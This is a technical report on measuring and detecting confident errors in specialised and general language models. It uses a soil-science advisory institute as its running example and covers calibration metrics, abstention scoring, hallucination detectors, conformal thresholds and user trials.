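The specialised model assigns at least 90% confidence to 120 answers, of which 36, or 30%, are wrong (95% interval 23% to 39%). The base model assigns that much confidence to 80 answers, of which 8, or 10%, are wrong (95% interval 5% to 19%). Overall, the specialised model gives only ten more wrong answers than the base model, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers with at least 90% confidence.

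These intervals assume that the questions are independent. If the confident answers are spread evenly over the 40 reports and have a correlation of 0.3 within reports, the intervals widen to about 21% to 41% and 5% to 20%. They still don't overlap, so the test gives much better evidence of a difference in confident errors than in accuracy.

### What each measure hides

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each confidence band:

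calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |confidence − accuracy|)

The calibration error is 0.6 × 25 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.15 × 20 = 26.8 points for the specialised model and 12.5 points for the base model. It doesn't show whether confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 55% of the time and states 55% confidence on every question has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Underconfidence also raises the error as much as overconfidence does.

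The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum of (confidence − result)²

A lower Brier score is better. The specialised model scores 0.28 and the base model 0.18. The specialised model would have scored 0.25 if it had stated 55% confidence on every question, so its stated confidence is worse than having no information about individual answers. The Brier score combines knowledge and calibration in one number, so it can't show which of the two is responsible for a poor result.

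The error rate among high-confidence answers is the easiest measure to explain to a farm adviser. But a model can get a low rate by being confident about only a few easy questions. The base model was confident on 40 fewer questions than the specialised model, which could in principle explain its lower error rate.

To check this, the institute can compare error rates when the models answer different shares of the questions. It treats each model as abstaining whenever its confidence is below a threshold, then lowers that threshold step by step.

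| Model answers when its confidence is | Specialised model: answer rate | Error rate | Base model: answer rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% or more | 85% | 39% | 70% | 23% |
| 40% or more | 100% | 45% | 100% | 40% |

When the base model answers 70% of the questions, 23% of its answers are wrong. When the specialised model answers only 60%, 30% of its answers are wrong. The base model's advantage therefore doesn't come only from declining more questions.

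The AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The specialised model scores 0.70 and the base model 0.83. The AUROC and the table of error rates depend only on the order of the answers, so halving all of a model's percentages would change neither. If advisers will see the percentages, the institute also needs the calibration error.

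### Scoring that rewards abstention

An ordinary test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps confident errors persist.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its argument with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. In soil science, a rate for a minor crop could be a similar case if it appears in only one report.

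Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but tests that grade answers only as right or wrong discourage this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. They conclude that developers who compete on these tests end up with models that guess, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't outweigh this.

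They propose changing the scoring of the main tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and the scorer would deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

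If each soil model answers only when it is at least 90% confident, the specialised model gives 84 right and 36 wrong answers, and the base model gives 72 right and 8 wrong.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Specialised model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −240 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the specialised model scores higher because it answers more questions. At *t* = 0.75, it scores 84 − 3 × 36 = −24, which is lower than the 0 a model would score by abstaining on every question. The base model scores 72 − 3 × 8 = 48. At *t* = 0.9, the base model scores 0 because exactly 90% of its confident answers are right.

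In a real test, the institute would announce each threshold and let the models decide when to answer. As *t* rises, a good model should answer fewer questions and get more than a share *t* of those answers right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testing for it doesn't require extracting a confidence percentage from the model.

### Objections to the argument

The argument is still theoretical, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it made fewer confident errors. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives partial support. They asked two small general models trivia questions in many wordings and settings, and looked at the questions the models had originally got wrong. At first, 36% of these were persistent confident errors, meaning the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When the team added an instruction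 to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%. But a question left this category if the model expressed doubt even once, so the drop overstates how often a user would see the doubt. The model could answer another 62% of the questions correctly in some other wording or setting, and the instruction hardly changed that share.

The new scoring also assumes that a model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. The specialised soil model loses points because only 70% of its answers at 95% confidence are right. It could follow the instructions perfectly and still score −24. The scoring reveals this overconfidence, but a developer would have to correct it through training.

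Advice also doesn't always fit into right, wrong or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and that a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. The soil institute's reference answers already deal with part of this problem by specifying when a model should ask for more information. For long answers, the institute could apply the penalty only if a critical point is wrong.

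### What confidence tests have found

Early results in astronomy were encouraging. In *AstroMLab 1*, Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested general models on the 4,425 multiple-choice questions that AstroSage's developers later used. They measured a model's confidence in each answer as the largest of the probabilities it gave the four options, divided by the sum of all four. They grouped the answers into 10-point confidence bands and compared the confidence in each band with the share of right answers. The correlation was 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and above 0.9 for several other leading models of the time. Most models were slightly underconfident.

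Small models did much worse. The correlation was 0.28 for Qwen 2 7B and −0.46 for Llama 3 8B, so Llama tended to be right less often when it was more confident. Many specialised models are built on models of this size.

Even a correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only six bands and shows that accuracy rises with confidence, not that the two match. A model that was 20 percentage points too confident in every band would have a correlation of 1.

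The result may not carry over to free-text answers either. On a multiple-choice question, the model divides its confidence among four options, one of which is right. In free text, it judges its own answer without seeing any alternatives, and may never have considered the right one. Ting and colleagues left open-ended questions for later work. The soil institute could test this by asking for the model's confidence on its 240 exam questions with and without the options. The specialised model got 44 of them right only when it saw the options. If it is as confident in its wrong free-text answers to those 44 as in its correct multiple-choice answers, its good calibration on multiple choice would be misleading.

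Newer models can also be confident when they are wrong. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists until a final detail rules one out. For example, Albert Einstein and Edward Witten both fit the description of a prominent theoretical physicist, but only Witten fits the final detail, that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The table shows each model's average stated confidence, out of 100.

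| Model | Less reasoning: right answers | Wrong answers | More reasoning: right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 62 | 88 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85 | 85 | 93 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 76 | 99 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 84 | 91 | 81 |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its confidence was useless for finding those errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 24% to 6%, but Claude was more confident in the wrong answers that remained. These averages don't show how many errors came with very high confidence, and the questions had only two options. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

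The study also found that between 36% and 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, occurred even though the model had correctly answered separate questions about both scientists, such as whether each had won the Nobel Prize. The model had the facts but did not apply them, which is evidence against the view that confident errors are mainly guesses. Rewarding abstention would help in these cases only if the model could detect when this happens.

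In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions with short free-text answers, which are closer to an open-ended test. They asked each model in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer.

| Model | Questions it claimed to know | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 7% |
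| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 33% |

High accuracy can make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. Gemini's claims about what it knew matched its actual results on 90.7% of the questions. If it had claimed to know every answer, the figure would have been 92.7%, the same as its accuracy.

### How further training changes calibration

The effect of further training on calibration is hard to predict. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than the purely pretrained versions with all three methods used to ask for confidence. A specialised model has usually had at least one additional round of training, either after instruction tuning or separately from it.

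*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics, using six models and 12 ways of calculating confidence, for a total of 216 combinations. The ranking of answers by confidence got worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them by a statistically significant amount, and better in 104, 47 of them significantly. Confidence tended to become too high when it was based on token probabilities and too low when it was based on agreement between answers. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

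Part of this change may occur because a model can't yet do the task before fine-tuning. When the researchers compared the first and last rounds of training instead, 110 combinations still got worse, but only two did so significantly. The study used general tasks, so it didn't measure the effect of training on scientific literature.

Two studies come closer, both in medicine. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical model, with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two tasks involving medical jargon. The base model was more accurate on both, and their calibration differed sharply. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that merging medical knowledge into general models significantly improved their calibration, and suggests that the merged models are less likely to state wrong information confidently. Neither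 study used soil science or questions like the institute's, so the institute has to measure both of its models.

Developers can also train models for calibration. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. Calibration improved on new questions from the same fields and on medical and legal questions outside them, while accuracy hardly changed. Park and colleagues rewarded small models both for right answers and for correctly reporting whether they knew them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of wrong answers among those it claimed to know fell from 33% to 27%. If the institute wants to keep its specialised model, such training may help more than training on more soil-science text.

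### Recording severity beside confidence

The confident-error rate counts every confident error equally, whatever its consequences. Suppose a farmer with crops on sandy soil at pH 5.5 asks how much lime to spread, and the model answers "7.5 tonnes per hectare" with 95% confidence. The British table gives 7, so a strict grader marks the answer wrong, but the extra half tonne costs the farmer a little money and does the field no harm. Another farmer asks how much copper to give sheep on land high in molybdenum, and the model, also with 95% confidence, recommends a dose high enough to kill some of the flock.

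The experts should therefore record how severe each wrong answer is as well as how confident the model was, and judge severity without seeing the confidence. Counting confident errors alone could rank the models in the wrong order. If 2 of the specialised model's 36 confident errors could cause serious damage, but 6 of the base model's 8 could, the base model would be more dangerous despite its much lower confident-error rate. With so few serious cases, the institute would need a larger test of high-consequence questions to confirm the difference.

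Severity can also determine the threshold for answering. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of *L*. They consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the use and the users. An institute that serves one group of farm advisers can estimate it more easily. *L* might be 1 for a small error in the lime rate, so the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. *L* might be 99 for the copper dose, which raises the threshold to 99%. Neither soil model is close to 99% accurate even on its most confident answers, so both should refer the farmer to a vet.

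## Detecting confident errors when there is no reference answer

The soil institute could count its models' confident errors because experts had graded every answer. When a farm adviser asks a new question, there is no reference answer, so the institute needs another way to spot possible errors. It can use a detector, a program that scores each answer for signs of error and flags those above a threshold. Staff can then withhold a flagged answer or pass it to an expert. Detectors also make mistakes, so the institute has to test them too.

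### Asking the same question several times

Many detectors assume that a model without the necessary knowledge will give different answers on different runs. But the wording of an answer can change while its advice stays the same, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the meanings of answers rather than their wording.

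1. Put the question to the model about ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *P* × ln *P*)

Here *P* is the probability of a group, which the full method calculates from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the group's share of the answers instead and works about as well.

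Suppose six of ten answers recommend 7 tonnes of lime, three recommend 10 tonnes and one recommends none. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10 = 2.3 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times.

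In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. (An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The models date from 2023 or earlier. The step that groups answers by meaning made mistakes, such as treating a year and an exact date in that year as different answers.

### Asking the model whether it was right

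A cheaper method asks the model to check its own answer. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had each model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was correct, with only "yes" or "no" allowed. They used the probabilities of the two words:

confidence = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the confidence in "yes" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%. Asking the model to state a percentage instead seems to work badly for scientific answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models mostly repeated a few high percentages, which had no correlation with accuracy on long scientific answers.

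On trivia questions answered from memory, the yes-or-no method gave five models AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86. The confidence figures were off by 18 to 41 points on average, so they were more useful for ranking answers than as percentages to show an adviser. Small models may rank their answers nearly as well as large ones. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that accuracy fell with smaller models and more specialised subjects, but confidence still ranked answers about as well.

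A model's last stage of training can make this signal less reliable. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, concentrates probability on whichever answer gets a slightly higher reward. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers has a similar effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found that a model trained on such preferences was poorly calibrated, while its base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. When Xie and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a final round of ordinary fine-tuning, its average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and its calibration error fell from 16 points to 3. They trained and tested it on the same seven tasks, so the gain could be smaller on an unfamiliar subject.

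### Reading the model's internal states

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states. An institute that runs its own model can record these and use them to train a classifier, a small program that sorts answers into likely right and likely wrong. For each answer in a set graded by experts, the classifier receives the grade and the internal state at the end of the answer, and it learns which patterns accompany errors.

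The classifier may learn patterns that apply only to its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier did worse when the questions came from a different dataset. A classifier trained on questions about lime and phosphate could therefore fail on questions about a new contaminant, where the institute would particularly want a warning.

### Errors that repeat

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and a consistency check cannot detect that error. Suppose that 36 of the specialised soil model's 90 wrong answers recur in every resample, and that these are the 36 it gave with 95% confidence. The check can then catch at most the other 54, or 60%. Even if it caught all 54 and wrongly flagged only 11 of the 110 right answers, an adviser who trusted the 135 unflagged answers would be misled by 36 of them, or 27%.

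Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder such errors are to detect. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 resampled answers meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. They tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and both sets of questions.

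| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is right | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

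Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. It often scored below 0.5 on self-consistent errors because they varied even less than the right answers did. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on internal states also fail fundamentally on these errors. Tan and colleagues' classifier, however, lost accuracy on them but remained useful.

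Part of the gap for semantic entropy follows from the definition, because an answer that never varies must have low entropy. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, therefore sorted errors by whether the main answer recurred, then scored them with measures of variation that did not reuse that sorting. The gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 model-dataset combinations. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of the total, depending on the model and the questions. The study counted an error as repeated if two of three answers agreed, a much looser standard than Tan and colleagues'.

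Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the question was repeated, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. This could help explain why, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), semantic entropy was poor at separating right from wrong clinical answers by three OpenAI models, even though the models were accurate. The performance of semantic entropy also varied between medical specialties.

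### Wrong with high certainty despite the knowledge

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered wrongly. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy.

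The study's preprint covers versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Instruction tuning made this worse. About 20% of the untuned Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of the largest Gemma model's errors was the same as that of a smaller one's, or slightly higher.

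For the tuned Mistral model on trivia, high-certainty errors from two different settings overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors were not random. One setting included an instruction that guessing was better than not answering, so the exact rates may not apply to farm advisers' questions. The published version of the study adds a classifier that uses the model's internal states, and Simhi and colleagues found that it worked better on these errors than existing methods.

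A model that is highly certain of a wrong answer under one wording of a question may not repeat it under others. Rewording the question may therefore expose the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, since the model gets the plain question right. It won't expose a misconception that the model repeats however the adviser asks. Resampling may also help if the right answer still has a fair chance of appearing. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that in 16% to 47% of the errors by instruction-tuned models, the right answer had substantial probability when the model began a wrong one. That share rose with model size.

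Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change from run to run, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that recur however the question is phrased, so readers comparing these studies should check which meaning applies.

### A second model of different origin

A second model may have knowledge that the first lacks. The simplest check asks both models the question and flags any disagreement. Tan and colleagues used the second model differently. They gave it the question together with the first model's answer, recorded its internal states and trained a classifier on them. The final score was a weighted average:

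score = (1 − λ) × first classifier's score + λ × second classifier's score

λ was chosen on separate data. For self-consistent errors by Qwen 2.5 7B on science questions, using a second model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.87, so the second model's size mattered more than its family in this case.

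The institute's base model is a weak second opinion. It was right on only 30 of the specialised model's 90 errors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would have been right on about 54, since its overall accuracy is 60%. Flagging disagreements would catch those 30 errors, plus any of the other 60 on which the two models gave different wrong answers. It would also flag the 20 questions that only the specialised model got right.

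Models from different companies make related errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one public test, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

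Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This is more encouraging than the 60% figure, but the two are compatible because they have different denominators. The 60% is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, whereas the denominator for the 9.6% also includes questions that Llama answered correctly.

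Two models trained on the same corpus are not independent checks, even if their base models differ, because they may have learned the same outdated sulphur rate. The institute should choose a second model that was not trained on its reports, or give the second model the current guidance to compare with the first model's answer.

### Checks against sources, calculations and units

A consistency check cannot distinguish a repeated error from a right answer, but a document or a calculation can still contradict the error. Checking claims against a source works as it does in grading, except that nobody has picked out the right source beforehand. A program has to search the current guidance, and a model or a person then decides whether the passages support the answer, contradict it or don't address it. Finding no passage is a reason for caution but does not show that the answer is wrong. Each document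 also needs a date, because otherwise an outdated document could appear to confirm the old sulphur rate.

Searching for every answer takes time and money. Xie and colleagues searched only when a model's confidence was low, and got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on trivia questions with 58% of the searches. Skipping searches this way is risky for an adviser, because the program also skips them when the model is confidently wrong. The institute should run the source check on every question where an error could do serious harm.

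A program can check some advice by recalculating it. If a model left out the subtraction in the liming rule and answered 33 tonnes instead of 7, the program would flag the error however confident the model was. A unit check would convert "7 kilograms per square metre" to 70 tonnes per hectare and flag that as well. The program must take the soil and land use from the adviser's question. If it takes them from the model's answer, and the model has wrongly assumed sand, the program will accept 7 tonnes for a peat meadow.

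These checks cover only what is in written rules or documents. The lime rule, for example, can't show whether drainage rather than acidity limits the crop.

### Does specialisation make repeated errors more common?

Specialisation may make confident errors harder to detect without a reference answer. A specialised model learns from one literature, in which papers often repeat one another's mistakes. The training may also teach it a uniform style, so that its answers vary less whether or not they are right. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage guessing, as *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That specialisation makes detection harder is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed.

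In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, the medical model's confidence was least trustworthy when it was high, which is when users are most inclined to believe an answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on a test of popular misconceptions recurred across different prompts, as expected of mistakes that are common in the training text. But errors on a medical test were more random, so a specialised subject does not by itself produce repeated errors.

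The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned three small models on question-answering tasks and tested seven detectors before and after. Accuracy rose by only a few points, but the AUROC of detectors based on repeated answers or on the probability of the answer rose by up to 0.14. The answers became more uniform in length, which probably removed meaningless variation that had interfered with the detectors. However, the study trained the models to answer short general questions rather than on the literature of a field, and it did not count repeated errors separately.

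To test whether specialised training makes errors harder to detect, the soil institute can resample each of its two models on the questions that model got wrong and compare how many errors recur. If 36 of the specialised model's 90 errors recur but only 8 of the base model's 80, the training has probably had that effect. The institute can then check whether the recurring errors match statements in the training reports.

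### How to test a detector

The institute needs answers it knows are wrong, including some stated confidently, and enough right answers to measure false alarms. The test has six steps.

1. Collect the model's own errors from graded tests. Add questions likely to produce confident errors, such as those on guidance that has changed, and put some questions that the model normally gets right in a new setting, as Simhi and colleagues did.
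2. Seed some errors by hand, by altering details in right answers as for testing a judge model. These are useful for testing source checks and second models. They are unsuitable for resampling, because the model did not produce them.
3. Resample the model's own errors and separate those that recur from those that vary. The number of resamples matters. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, 15 resamples will miss this 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).
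4. Use a separate set of questions, from other reports, to train any classifier and to set the threshold. Choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of right answers, such as 10%. This share is the false-alarm rate.
5. On the test questions, report the share of errors caught, separately for repeated errors, varying errors and errors that could do serious harm. Report the false-alarm rate again, since it may differ from the one on the earlier set.
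6. Repeat the test on topics that played no part in setting up the detector, and whenever the model changes.

The separate results matter more than the total. Suppose the institute tests two detectors on the specialised model's 90 errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10% for each:

| Detector | Varying errors caught (of 54) | Repeated errors caught (of 36) | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 43 | 0 | 48% |
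| Source and calculation checks | 27 | 20 | 52% |

The two detectors catch nearly the same number of errors in total, but only the source and calculation checks catch any repeated errors. They catch 20 of 36, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 70% even if the errors are independent, so the institute needs to test them on more repeated errors to state the rate precisely. It could also use both detectors together, but it would then have to measure their combined false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 20%.

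An error detector must be retested after the model is trained further, because a detector that worked on the base model may not work on the new version. In the question-answering tests of *Confident in a Confidence Score*, fine-tuning made confidence scores worse at identifying right answers in 35 of 72 cases. The score that worked best also changed from one round of training to the next.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

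Conformal methods set a detector's threshold so that a chosen error rate has a mathematical limit. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compare the suspicion score of a new answer with the scores of *n* earlier answers known to be right:

*p* = (1 + number of right answers with a score at least as high) / (1 + *n*)

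Suppose the institute has 99 right answers, and three of them look at least as suspicious as a new answer. Then *p* = 4/100 = 0.04 for the new answer. If the institute flags every answer with a *p* of 0.05 or less, it will flag at most 5% of right answers on average. Li and colleagues extend this method to several scores at once, with stricter thresholds because using more scores creates more chances of a false alarm.

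This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors. The detector passes a repeated error with a low suspicion score, just as it passes a correct answer.

Conformal abstention limits the wrong answers themselves. The model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, and the institute chooses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

Here *n* is the number of graded questions, including those on which the model abstains. Suppose the institute wants wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions. With a threshold of 95% confidence, the base model answers 8 of the 200 questions wrongly, so the result is 9/201 = 4.5%, which meets the target. The specialised model answers 36 wrongly, which gives 37/201 = 18.4%. No higher confidence level is available as a threshold for the specialised model, so it could meet the target only by abstaining on every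 question.

The 5% limit is a percentage of all questions, not of the answers that advisers receive. At that threshold, the base model answers only 80 of the 200 questions, and 10% of those answers are wrong. The limit is also an average over topics, so the model could meet it while doing very well on lime and badly on peat.

The guarantee depends above all on future questions resembling the graded ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same collection. A drought, a new regulation or a newly discovered contaminant can change what advisers ask, and the calculation does not detect such changes. The 200 questions also do not fully meet this assumption because they come in groups of five from 40 reports, while new enquiries will often concern other reports. The institute could reduce this problem by setting the threshold with one question from each of many reports. It should then keep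 grading answers to a random sample of real enquiries, including unflagged answers, and recalculate the threshold when the questions or the error rate change.

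## Trying the advice out with its users and deciding what to allow

The tests so far assess only the model's answer, but the effect on a field depends on how someone uses that answer. Suppose a farmer asks how much lime to spread at pH 5.5. The model gives the correct rates for crops on sand, crops on clay and grass on peat, and an expert would grade the answer as fully correct. The farmer has a peat meadow, which needs no lime, but thinks of it as heavy black soil and spreads the 10 tonnes per hectare meant for clay. A neighbour whose soil test is six years old is told "about 7 tonnes, if your soil test is recent" and overlooks the condition because the rest of the answer is so clear and fluent. To find failures like these, an institute has to let people use the model and then grade their decisions.

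### The best evidence comes from medicine

The largest study of this problem is a randomised trial from the University of Oxford with 1,298 online participants, selected to represent British adults. As Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, explain, participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for instance see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its usual sources, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The published paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gives these averages:

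| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing a course of action. Their accuracy on conditions was about 60 percentage points lower than that of the models alone. The gap on the course of action was only about 12 points, partly because the models alone were right little more than half the time. The course of action matters more for advice, so an institute should also test whether its model recommends the right action when given all the facts.

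The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), they found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading replies. Slight differences in wording could produce very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad recommendations that users could not tell apart. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice.

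The size of the effect may not carry over to soil science. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Participants also had to pick out the important details from a written scenario about someone else, while farm advisers are used to describing a soil and a crop. But an adviser can still forget to mention the peat, so the institute needs to measure how often its own users leave out such details.

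### Trials in other fields

A laboratory trial found a similar gap between test scores and practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models of the time. Such models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet only 5.2% of the people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but chance could explain this difference (*p* = 0.059).

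Only nine people in the whole trial completed the main sequence, so the true completion rate with a model could have been anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the rate without one. An institute should choose tasks that a reasonable proportion of its participants can complete, or its trial will be just as inconclusive.

During the trial, people who had a model became less convinced that it was helping, while people without one became more convinced that it would have helped them. Asking advisers whether they want a model is therefore a poor way to predict its value.

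Studies with farmers report encouraging figures on use and satisfaction, but these are weaker evidence than farmers' decisions. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a net promoter score of about 60 from a study of 800 farmers using services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who are critical of it. A farmer who is given the wrong lime rate can be very happy with the advice until the harvest. In the *Kissan-Dost* (2026) trial, farmers spent 15 days without any aid, 15 with a dashboard of sensor readings and 15 with a chatbot. They had mostly stopped using the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot nearly every day. Every site went through the phases in the same order, so changes in the weather or the crop could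 explain part of the difference.

Users may also overlook faults that trained reviewers notice. In a pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) had people try three chatbots and fill in a questionnaire, while trained annotators assessed the conversations. It converted both the answers and the assessments into risk scores from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 2.0 from users and 3.6 from annotators, and a travel planner scored 1.7 and 3.1. For the third chatbot, which discussed television series, the users' score was higher than the annotators'. The two groups answered different questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

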